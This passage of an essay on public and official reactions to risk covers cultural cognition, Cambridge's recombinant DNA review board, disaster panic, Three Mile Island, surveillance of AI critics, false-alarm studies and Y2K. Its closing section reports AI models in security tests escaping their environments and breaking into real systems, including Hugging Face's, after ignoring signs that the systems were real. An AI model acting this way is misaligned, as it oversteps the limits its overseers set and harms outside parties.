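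Cultural cognition researchers place people on two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. People who value equality and shared responsibility readily believe that an industry is dangerous, because that belief supports controlling it. The same belief threatens free enterprise and established authority, so people who value those readily doubt it. On this account, a dispute about a chemical plant is partly about who should have power over whom.

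In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that expert cost-benefit analysis leaves this argument out. They concede that the omission may also be the best thing about such analysis, since it keeps the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life the state approves of.

Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is itself a kind of flawed reasoning, because people absorb the beliefs of those around them and their moral commitments bias their judgement of facts. He argued that knowing how someone came to hold a false belief doesn't make the belief a value, and that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. Kahan and Slovic replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that anyone truly committed to democracy can't simply dismiss public perceptions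 as errors.

A later survey, reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), bears on whether better education would settle such disputes. Kahan and six colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and numeracy, measured their worldviews, and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People with high scores were slightly less worried on average than people with low scores, and further apart in their ratings, the opposite of what would be expected if ignorance explained the disagreement. Concern rose a little with test scores among egalitarian, community-minded people and fell among hierarchical individualists. Higher scorers in both groups were less worried about nuclear power, but the gap between the groups was again wider among them.

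Kahan argues that this happens because one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but holding the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. People who are good with evidence therefore use that skill to defend what their group believes. The survey measured people only once, so it can't show that teaching them science would increase disagreement, and on most scientific questions no such split exists. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that ignorance alone explains why people disagree about risk.

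The result is also awkward for Kahan's side of the argument with Sunstein. The two groups disagreed about how dangerous climate change is, which is largely a factual matter, and the scientific evidence supported one group more than the other. The well-informed sceptics were using their knowledge to defend a mistake. Experts have worldviews too, which is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't make every belief about the facts equally good.

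A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of harm, *p*, times the loss, *L*, exceeds the precaution's cost, *C*. This rule helps to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. A community that especially objects to harms nobody chose can multiply *L* by a weight, *w*, and act when *w* × *p* × *L* exceeds *C*. If a precaution would otherwise require a probability of 1 per cent, a weight of 10 lowers that threshold to 0.1 per cent. Kuran and Sunstein could accept such a weight from citizens who know the facts. But no weight can justify a precaution against a harm whose probability is zero, such as 5G masts spreading a virus.

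Many real objections combine the two. A family that objects to a waste dump because nobody consulted them has a fair complaint even if the dump is harmless. The remedy is to consult or compensate them, but their complaint is not evidence that the dump causes cancer. Distrust can also reasonably raise someone's estimate of *p* when the only evidence comes from a company with something to lose. That estimate should fall if independent measurements show the company was right.

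### The Cambridge review board

Kahan and colleagues admit that it is hard to design a procedure that respects different worldviews and still gets the facts right. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, had tried one 30 years earlier. The dispute was over recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists themselves had paused some of these experiments in 1974 because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or cancer. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 up to P4.

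Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The historian Robin Scheffler recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements in February. The notice mentioned a plan to "renovate" some space but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and one said he would move his offices if the university built it.

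In June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recalls that a residents' committee wrote that an accident might be worse than a nuclear explosion, because death could be slow. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called a public hearing. Cambridge Day (2026) quotes his warning that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt, later extended by three more months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a critical account from 1976, the halt covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment.

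The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, appointed residents to it. In his letter to the council for the City of Cambridge (1976), he argued that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would have spent its time fighting over the neutral members. He also decided against a board of scientists, because they disagreed among themselves and most had fixed opinions. The members included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. *A Controversy On Tape* gives the total as nine and names another member, Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science.

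The board met twice a week for about four months and worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Its members unanimously agreed that the research could go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed with the board's work.

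In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to turn almost all of the board's recommendations into law, with even Vellucci in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, try to detect whether altered bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee oversaw all the work. The council banned the most hazardous class of experiments and set a fine of $200 a day for violations.

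The feared epidemic never came, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research anywhere in the 50 years since. Within a few years, many scientists considered the early fears exaggerated, partly because the weakened strain of bacteria used in most experiments could not settle in the human gut. The alarm was false, but the halt is hard to call an overreaction. Nobel laureates disagreed about the danger at the time, and the halt delayed one class of experiments in one city for six months, which did far less harm than a permanent ban would have done.

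The board's record supports careful deliberation more than it supports the public's first reaction. After 100 hours of evidence and discussion, its nine members rejected the view, held by many of their neighbours, that the research was too dangerous for the city. They also asked for protections that laboratory workers and residents had good reason to want. But deliberation did not cover every danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility that someone might use the technique as a weapon.

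The rules did not drive the industry away either. In 1981 the council extended them to private companies by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city two years later, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance helped to anchor the industry in Cambridge. One likely reason, given in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, is that clear rules made lenders and developers confident enough to pay for laboratories. But companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and might have come anyway. The history of one city can show that an industry can thrive under strict rules, but not how much of its growth the rules caused.

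## The view that crowds rarely panic and officials overreact

Sunstein and Slovic disagree about whether public fear is a mistake, but both write mainly about the public. Some sociologists who study disasters think officials' fear often does more damage than the public's. They find that people in fires, earthquakes and air raids mostly stay orderly and help one another. Officials who expect panic may hide bad news or impose controls to prevent it.

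### What disaster researchers mean by panic

In everyday speech, panic can mean any strong fear. In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) starts from a narrower dictionary definition: excessive alarm that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety". By this definition, a terrified person who queues on a smoky staircase hasn't panicked. Neither has someone who runs from a collapsing tower, because running is sensible. Popular accounts usually add that panicking people trample others to save themselves.

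Panic in this sense seems to be rare. American researchers who studied the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in the center's nearly 700 field studies. He had come to believe that social scientists should stop using the word.

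A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977. About 1,200 people were in the main room, which had three exits. A handful tried the front exit, met smoke and flames, and came back, while the others filed calmly towards the two side exits. When the fire reached the room, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but few endangered others. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. If so, a manager who played down the fire to keep the room calm would have made things worse.

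Blaming panic can also hide other people's mistakes. Eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. About 25 had fallen when the doors opened, and those nearest formed a cordon to protect them, but people further back didn't know and kept pushing. The building could not safely hold the 8,000 who were waiting. In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 at a football stadium where the exits were locked, and some 130 people died.

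Clarke's explanation is that people in danger follow the same rules as on any other day and help those next to them. When an airliner crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, passengers lifted a row of seats off a trapped woman, and one man let six to eight others out before he left.

The evidence has gaps. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to measure how rare panic is. Much of the testimony comes from survivors, who may prefer to remember that they behaved well. The definition also makes panic hard to find, since almost any flight from a real fire looks sensible afterwards. Most people in the disasters studied could see or feel the danger, but people near a damaged reactor can't see radiation and must rely on what officials tell them.

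### Elite panic

Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, describe three ways in which panic involves elites, meaning officials, executives and others with power. Elites fear that the public will panic, they cause panic, and they panic themselves. The argument draws partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax letters, and they call it "evocative, not definitive".

Fear of public panic was common before 1 January 2000, when many people expected computers to fail because of how they stored dates. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, came to worry more about overreaction than about the computers. Officials who fear panic are tempted to reassure people too much. Clarke gives the example of the US Army, whose representatives said no gas could escape while it destroyed its old chemical weapons. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then said nobody had been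 in danger. Many people stopped trusting it, and they might ignore its instructions in a serious leak.

Officials can cause alarm by contradicting one another, and they can act rashly on poor information. But if a frightened crowd that acts sensibly hasn't panicked, neither has a frightened official who does the same. An official who orders a costly evacuation on the best evidence available may turn out to be wrong without having panicked.

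### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Perrow's main example, is near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The accident began on 28 March 1979, and a stuck valve soon left the core short of cooling water. For several days, nobody knew how the accident would end. Walker (2004) concludes in *Three Mile Island* that the plant released too little radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. Walker was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors, though he is often critical of it.

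The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, at first kept the seriousness of the accident from the public and even from government officials. According to Clarke, its representatives were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Over the next two days, people in the area heard messages that were hard to reconcile.

| When | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Governor Richard Thornburgh | There is no cause for alarm, even for pregnant women and small children |
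| Friday morning | The governor's press secretary | Everyone within ten miles should stay indoors with the windows shut |
| Friday, about 11.20 am | A siren in Harrisburg | An emergency signal, apparently set off by accident |
| Friday, 12.30 pm | Thornburgh | Pregnant women and preschool children within five miles should leave |
| Friday afternoon | An NRC official, quoted by a news agency | The reactor could melt down |
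| Later on Friday | The NRC | There is "no imminent danger" of a meltdown |

Officials were almost as confused in private. On Friday morning, NRC staff near Washington heard that the plant had released radiation measuring 1,200 millirems (12 millisieverts) an hour. In less than two hours, exposure at that rate would exceed 20 millisieverts, the yearly dose at which Japan later ordered evacuations. Harold Collins, one of the staff, phoned the state's emergency agency and recommended evacuating people up to five miles downwind. Neither he nor his superiors had checked with their colleagues at the plant or with the five commissioners who headed the NRC.

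About an hour later, better readings arrived. Aircraft away from the plant were measuring 20 to 25 millirems an hour, and the state's figure was 1.5. At 1.5 millirems an hour, a person would have to stay outdoors for nearly eight weeks to reach 20 millisieverts.

Thornburgh had not acted on Collins's advice. He had never heard of Collins, and he knew that a mass evacuation would itself put people at risk. When he called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, to ask whether the advice was based on a mistake, Hendrie didn't know. Hendrie had already told his colleagues that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

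The commissioners then discussed what they would tell a friend with a pregnant wife and small children, and agreed that the family would do well to leave if it could do so without great disruption. Hendrie told Thornburgh that he would move his own family, "because we don't know what is going to happen". Thornburgh issued the advice and closed 23 schools, while saying that radiation was no higher than the day before.

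By then, engineers had found a large bubble of hydrogen in the reactor, which made the core harder to cool. On Friday afternoon, Hendrie told Thornburgh there was about a 5 per cent chance of a release large enough to require evacuation out to 20 miles, and perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a meltdown.

### The 144,000 who left

About 3,500 of the pregnant women and preschool children living within five miles left, or 83 per cent of them. But around 144,000 people left from within 15 miles, some 40 times as many.

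The larger figure comes from a telephone survey that Mountain West Research carried out for the NRC in July and August 1979. The researchers set quotas by distance, interviewing 450 households within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles, and 200 between ten and 15 miles, as well as smaller groups up to 55 miles away (Budnitz, 1980, *Research Information Letter # 82*). From the answers they estimated that 39 per cent of the people within 15 miles had left. Those who left travelled 100 miles on average, stayed away for five days, and mostly went to friends or relatives.

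The sample included 1,000 households inside the 15-mile circle, so chance alone could make the estimate too high or too low by at least three percentage points, or about 11,000 people. Respondents were also recalling events from three to five months earlier. Other surveys produced somewhat higher totals, so 144,000 may be too low, but it is very unlikely that only the people Thornburgh had addressed left.

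The survey shows how many people left, but not whether they panicked. Walker describes jammed telephone lines, queues for petrol and heavy traffic, but also a calm public. The police chief of Middletown, where about a fifth of residents left, said he saw no sign of panic. A television crew looking for fleeing families there found empty streets. The crew then surrounded a pickup truck loaded with possessions and learned that its owners were moving into town. A sports arena in Hershey prepared for up to 14,000 people but never housed more than 180 at a time. The Nation's *Grace Under Pressure in Harrisburg* (1979) also reported that people near the plant were calm and even joking.

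Supporters of nuclear power often see the episode differently. Devanney, in *The NRC at Three Mile Island*, points out that the 1957 fire at Windscale in England released over 1,000 times as much of the most harmful radioactive material as Three Mile Island, yet caused no panic and no evacuation. People's reactions, then, don't simply follow the size of a release. But Windscale is a poor model for keeping people calm, because the secrecy that followed the fire was one reason Cumbrian farmers still distrusted government scientists 30 years later.

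Much of this dispute is about whether "panic" means wild or selfish behaviour, or far more people leaving than the radiation justified. There is very little evidence of the first, but by what is now known, most of those who left didn't need to. They had to decide without knowing how the accident would end, though, and leaving was cheap, with households that left spending $198 on average. At Hendrie's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a major release, leaving made sense for any family that would have paid about $4,000 ($198 divided by 0.05) to be elsewhere when it happened. Families didn't have his estimate, but nothing they heard on Friday gave them good reason to assume a lower one.

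Waiting was also reasonable. Hendrie expected six to 12 hours' notice of any major release, enough time for most people to drive away. But waiting meant trusting officials to give the warning promptly, and they had spent Friday contradicting one another.

The case supports some parts of Clarke and Chess's argument better than others. Metropolitan Edison withheld information because it feared public panic. Contradictory messages from officials probably added to the alarm, since 51 per cent of those who left did so on Friday. But officials also learned about the hydrogen bubble that day, and some people would have left however clearly and honestly officials had explained it.

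It is harder to show that officials themselves panicked. Thornburgh told President Carter that the NRC had overreacted, but Walker considers the staff's advice sensible given what they believed, and blames their mistake on poor communications and unclear lines of authority. When another senior staff member pressed for an evacuation that afternoon, the commissioners waited for better information. Hendrie later recalled thinking, "Let's not panic ourselves into unfortunate and precipitous actions."

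### The policing of AI's opponents

By 2026, some American police and intelligence agencies were treating opposition to AI as a possible source of terrorism. In May, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local police pool intelligence.

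Analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote in one report that the disruption AI might cause over the next five years could lead to large protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public guide to extremism from the FBI or Homeland Security. The analysts also expected "paranoid views regarding AI" to spread after the trial of the leader of the Zizians. Three members of this small group, which is obsessed with the danger of AI, face murder charges. Many AI researchers hold a milder version of the same fear, so it is a very poor way to identify dangerous people.

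Another fusion centre, housed by the Philadelphia police, sent a bulletin to other agencies in December 2025. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre's analysts had searched social media for posts against data centres. They found someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but they also included a Facebook meme and references to a revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution generally protects, as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. They admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area.

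Using protest as a warning sign produces many false alarms, because protesters far outnumber attackers. Suppose that a million people speak out against data centres and ten of them would attack one. If analysts flag nine of the ten, along with 5 per cent of everyone else, they will have a list of about 50,000 people, only one in 5,600 of whom would attack. These false alarms do far more damage than a smoke detector's, because a police file can harm its subject and fear of having one may keep other people from speaking out.

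Officials had reasons for concern. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. Neither the shooting nor the firebombing shows that watching lawful protest would have helped, and both targeted homes outside Philadelphia, though the Philadelphia analysts could claim to have foreseen the danger because they wrote four months before the two attacks.

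The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* makes a more careful case for police attention. Counterterrorism agencies usually look for organisations, money trails and a clear ideology, but a resident enraged by a planning decision may have none of these. The police, the electricity company and the data centre's operator may each know part of what such a person is doing, so they have reason to share information. The group recommends looking for a specific target, scouting of a site, the ability to carry out an attack, and steps towards one, rather than relying on opposition to AI alone.

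The same group warns against securitisation, which means treating a political or social dispute as a security threat. Most opponents of data centres act lawfully and have practical worries such as electricity prices, water and noise. Treating them all as potential extremists would put peaceful campaigners under suspicion and make the few dangerous people harder to find. The group also cites a West Point analysis that suggests some people may turn to violence if they believe they cannot protest peacefully. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) also discusses the recent violence and the danger of over-securitising legitimate concerns.

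Civil-liberties lawyers object to this policing even if it never provokes anyone. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that the bulletin associated terrorism with "legitimate, popular political concerns". Pennsylvania had made a similar mistake before. In 2010 its governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. The Miami Herald, citing WIRED, reports that officials removed or arrested speakers at data centre hearings in at least six states. That count doesn't distinguish people who disrupted a meeting from people who said something unwelcome.

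### Foreign agents and critical infrastructure

In September the Justice Department issued a notice that could affect far more people. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the notice told citizens and non-citizens that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals, including at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The notice names no particular protests. Klippenstein infers that it targeted AI's opponents because, two days earlier, President Trump had written of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China.

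Officials and politicians cite Chinese influence as their reason. In June, Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a group of left-wing non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Cotton claimed the money ultimately came from the Chinese government. Senior House Republicans asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on similar campaigns.

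A government may reasonably investigate whether a foreign state is secretly paying for political campaigns. But evidence about one donor's network wouldn't show that China created the wider opposition, which includes hundreds of local groups in 42 states. A notice that covers anyone who furthers a foreign power's "goals" is also much broader than an investigation of hidden payments. If China would benefit from slower American construction, a farmer who objects to a data centre next door could count as furthering China's goals without having heard of Singham.

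AI industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already have. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that this would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. In August an advocacy organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called for the designation, arguing that nearly every other kind of critical infrastructure now depends on AI. Boguslaw's unnamed sources predict that its main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics, but Congress or the White House could write limits on surveillance into any new rules.

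"Elite panic" is not always the best name for these measures. The New York analysts seem to have feared mass unrest, but Gizmodo suggests that a threat of terrorism also gives an administration friendly to the AI industry a convenient reason to watch its critics. Maor's work on deliberate overreaction allows for such a motive. Monitoring lawful speech can be disproportionate to the danger whether officials are frightened or calculating, but clearer information about the risk would help only if they were frightened.

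### Calm people can still demand costly policies

Research on panic covers the minutes or days when people are in danger. A policy overreaction usually develops over months or years, through petitions, hearings and elections. People can stay calm throughout that process and still ask for a law that does more harm than good.

This is why the work of Quarantelli and Clarke doesn't refute Kuran and Sunstein, who describe availability cascades that can form among calm people. Clarke accepts that societies have overreacted to witches, drugs and sex, in what scholars call moral panics. The orderly queues at a burning nightclub are therefore little evidence of whether voters will judge pesticides or reactors correctly. Nor does the fact that people left Harrisburg calmly in 1979 show whether the later slump in American nuclear construction was wise.

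The research undermines a common excuse for secrecy, that people will panic if they hear bad news. It also makes it harder to blame the public alone for bad policy. At Love Canal, officials helped spread the fear that led to the Superfund law, so if that law was an overreaction, they share the blame.

Peaceful people can also be wrong about a risk. Residents at a planning meeting may act lawfully and still overestimate how much water a data centre will use. The police then have no good reason to open a file on them, but the council doesn't have to refuse the permit.

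## The view that societies more often react too little and too late

Failing to act on a real danger can do great harm. In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* described 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and examined whether governments could have acted sooner at a lower cost. The agency, which advises the European Union, asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did, according to its *Twelve late lessons*. A second volume, published under the same title in 2013, added more cases, including leaded petrol.

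### Asbestos and leaded petrol

| Hazard | Early warning | First binding limits | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, in Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 |
| Lead in petrol, in the United States | 1925 | 1973 | 1996 |
| Ozone-destroying gases (CFCs), by treaty | 1974 | 1987 | 1996, in rich countries |

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming the workers who breathed it. Britain did not make factories control the dust until 1931. An edie news report on the first volume, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, puts deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands.

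The 101 years between Deane's warning and the British ban make the failure look worse than it was. Her report was a good reason to ventilate factories, but not to ban asbestos, which also stopped fires from spreading. The 33 years without any rules on dust are much harder to excuse.

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. In 1924 several workers died of lead poisoning at plants that made the additive, and in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. For the next 40 years, the companies that sold the additive paid for most of that research.

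The European Environment Agency attributes such delays to the fact that prevention has a clear, immediate cost and everyone can see who will pay it, while the harm from doing nothing usually comes later and falls on people nobody can identify in advance. An asbestos manufacturer in 1931 could calculate what new fans would cost that year, but nobody could predict which of its workers would be dying of cancer in 1960.

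These histories have a weakness as evidence about how often societies react too little, because the editors chose hazards that had turned out to be serious. Factory inspectors and scientists also warned of harms that never occurred, and a book about asbestos can't show how many such warnings there were.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency also looked for cases of needless precaution. It invited industry to submit examples but found none strong enough for the first volume. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from four works by critics of such regulation, including Wildavsky's *But Is It True?*.

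Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence had given "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the danger did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, and turned to individual journal articles only if there were no reviews.

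| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, Love Canal |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution risked causing another harm | 6 | Alar, nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin |

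Some of the critics' examples were very poor. Their lists of false alarms included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

One of the four genuine cases was the American swine flu programme of 1976. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December the government knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

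Ford's decision was still probably reasonable. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the threshold rule that forecasters use would justify spending the $135 million if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5 per cent. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that it was an overreaction. But one government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, an idea his committee never properly discussed. Storage would have avoided the nerve disease, though officials feared that they could not distribute the vaccine fast enough once people fell ill.

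The other three cases were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease caused another severe outbreak, but it didn't. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiation, which kills bacteria in food.

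### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their figures can't support this. The 88 cases were the ones critics had chosen to complain about, not a random sample of regulations, and the missed warnings in the two volumes were chosen because they had ended badly. Comparing the two lists therefore can't show how often regulators make each mistake. The 88 cases do show that critics of regulation had called many things false alarms on weak evidence.

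The count of four also depends on how much proof of safety the reviewers required. It is very hard to prove that something never causes harm; the international agency that classifies carcinogens had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in every one, the total would rise from four to 36. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

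A more serious problem is that the study counted a case as a real risk if people were exposed to a hazard, however small the risk or expensive the response. It lists both Love Canal and the Superfund programme as real risks. Kuran and Sunstein complained that the response cost too much. The study counts only responses to dangers that didn't exist, so it doesn't test that claim or most other allegations of overreaction, which concern expensive responses to real dangers.

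The review also covers only government actions. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, but British vaccination rates fell. Because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner classified the scare as an unregulated alarm. The scare is among the most important cases on the list for judging whether public fear does harm.

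### The harm that precautions do

Wildavsky believed that societies become safer mainly by trying new things, learning from mistakes and growing richer. A rule that forbids anything not yet proved safe would also block discoveries that save lives. Sunstein similarly argues that every precaution carries its own risks. Their argument applies the European Environment Agency's point about hidden harms to precaution itself, since someone who dies because a useful technology was never approved is as hard to identify as a future victim of asbestos.

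Food irradiation shows how this can happen. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963, withdrew permission in 1968 after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and approved almost nothing more until the 1980s. International reviews then found irradiated food safe. By one estimate, illness from contaminated food was costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, and the Department of Agriculture calculated that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its cost. Hansen and Tickner correctly reply that cleaner factories could have prevented the same illnesses, but they found no clear evidence that the lack of irradiation had made factories any cleaner.

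They also argue that even mistaken precautions can encourage innovation. The swine flu programme, for example, left behind a national system for tracking disease. But almost any large public project produces something useful, and the government might have achieved more by spending the same money on disease tracking from the start.

Regulators can sometimes reduce one risk without creating another. Nitrites stop deadly botulism bacteria from growing in bacon and ham, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form carcinogens in the body. A ban might have prevented some cancers but caused food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which keeps the carcinogens from forming. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths, and the meat was still protected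 against botulism.

### The year 2000 problem

When a precaution works, it can be hard to tell that there was a danger. The European Environment Agency considered the year 2000 computer problem as a possible false alarm for a later study. As Thomas (2017) explains, many computer systems stored years as two digits and treated them all as twentieth-century years. A program that subtracts 65 from 99 correctly finds that someone born in 1965 turns 34 in 1999. A year later, it subtracts 65 from 00 and gets minus 65 instead of 35.

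*Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a Slate article, estimates that governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on Y2K repairs. The IDB, a development bank with fewer than 2,500 employees, needed $17 million for its systems. The failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor. A video shop charged a New York customer a $91,000 late fee, and some satellites were out of action for hours.

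Suppose 1,000 important systems would have failed and engineers repaired 990 of them. The public would have seen ten failures, the same number as if only ten systems had ever been faulty. Nobody can tell which was true from the outcome in one well-prepared country, so sceptics pointed to countries that had done much less.

| Country | Preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $100 billion, about $360 a person | Few serious failures |
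| Britain | £20 billion, about £340 a person | Few serious failures |
| Italy | National programme began in January 1999 | Few serious failures |
| Russia | Spent far less than Britain | Few serious failures |
| Paraguay | Spent little | Few serious failures |

These results surprised the experts. Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had expected enough disruption for the government to declare martial law, and that the US State Department had allowed non-essential staff to leave Russia. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported early in 1999 that only six countries in sub-Saharan Africa had national programmes.

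Comparing countries by their Y2K spending is less damaging to the big spenders than it looks. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that poorer countries, and Russia, depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Countries that started late could also use what others had learned. For example, engineers had feared that lifts would stop until about a year of testing showed that they wouldn't, and a country that began in 1999 didn't have to pay for those tests.

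The faults were real. In 1998, audits of 100,000 personal computers in Britain found that a quarter could not handle the change of date. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* argues that the outcome could have been very different if organisations had ignored the faults. But Italy was a rich country with plenty of computers, and its late start on repairs seems to have done little damage. Some of the money spent elsewhere probably achieved very little, even if the repairs as a whole were necessary. Public behaviour added little to the cost. USINFO (2000) found that some people stockpiled goods and at least one bank ran out of cash for a day, but there was no real panic.

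### AI models that broke out of tests

The dispute over missed warnings became urgent for AI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models hacked the systems around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew OpenAI's models were responsible. The breach was serious but did limited damage, and many people called it a warning shot.

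Other companies soon reported similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Meta disclosed one of its own. Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

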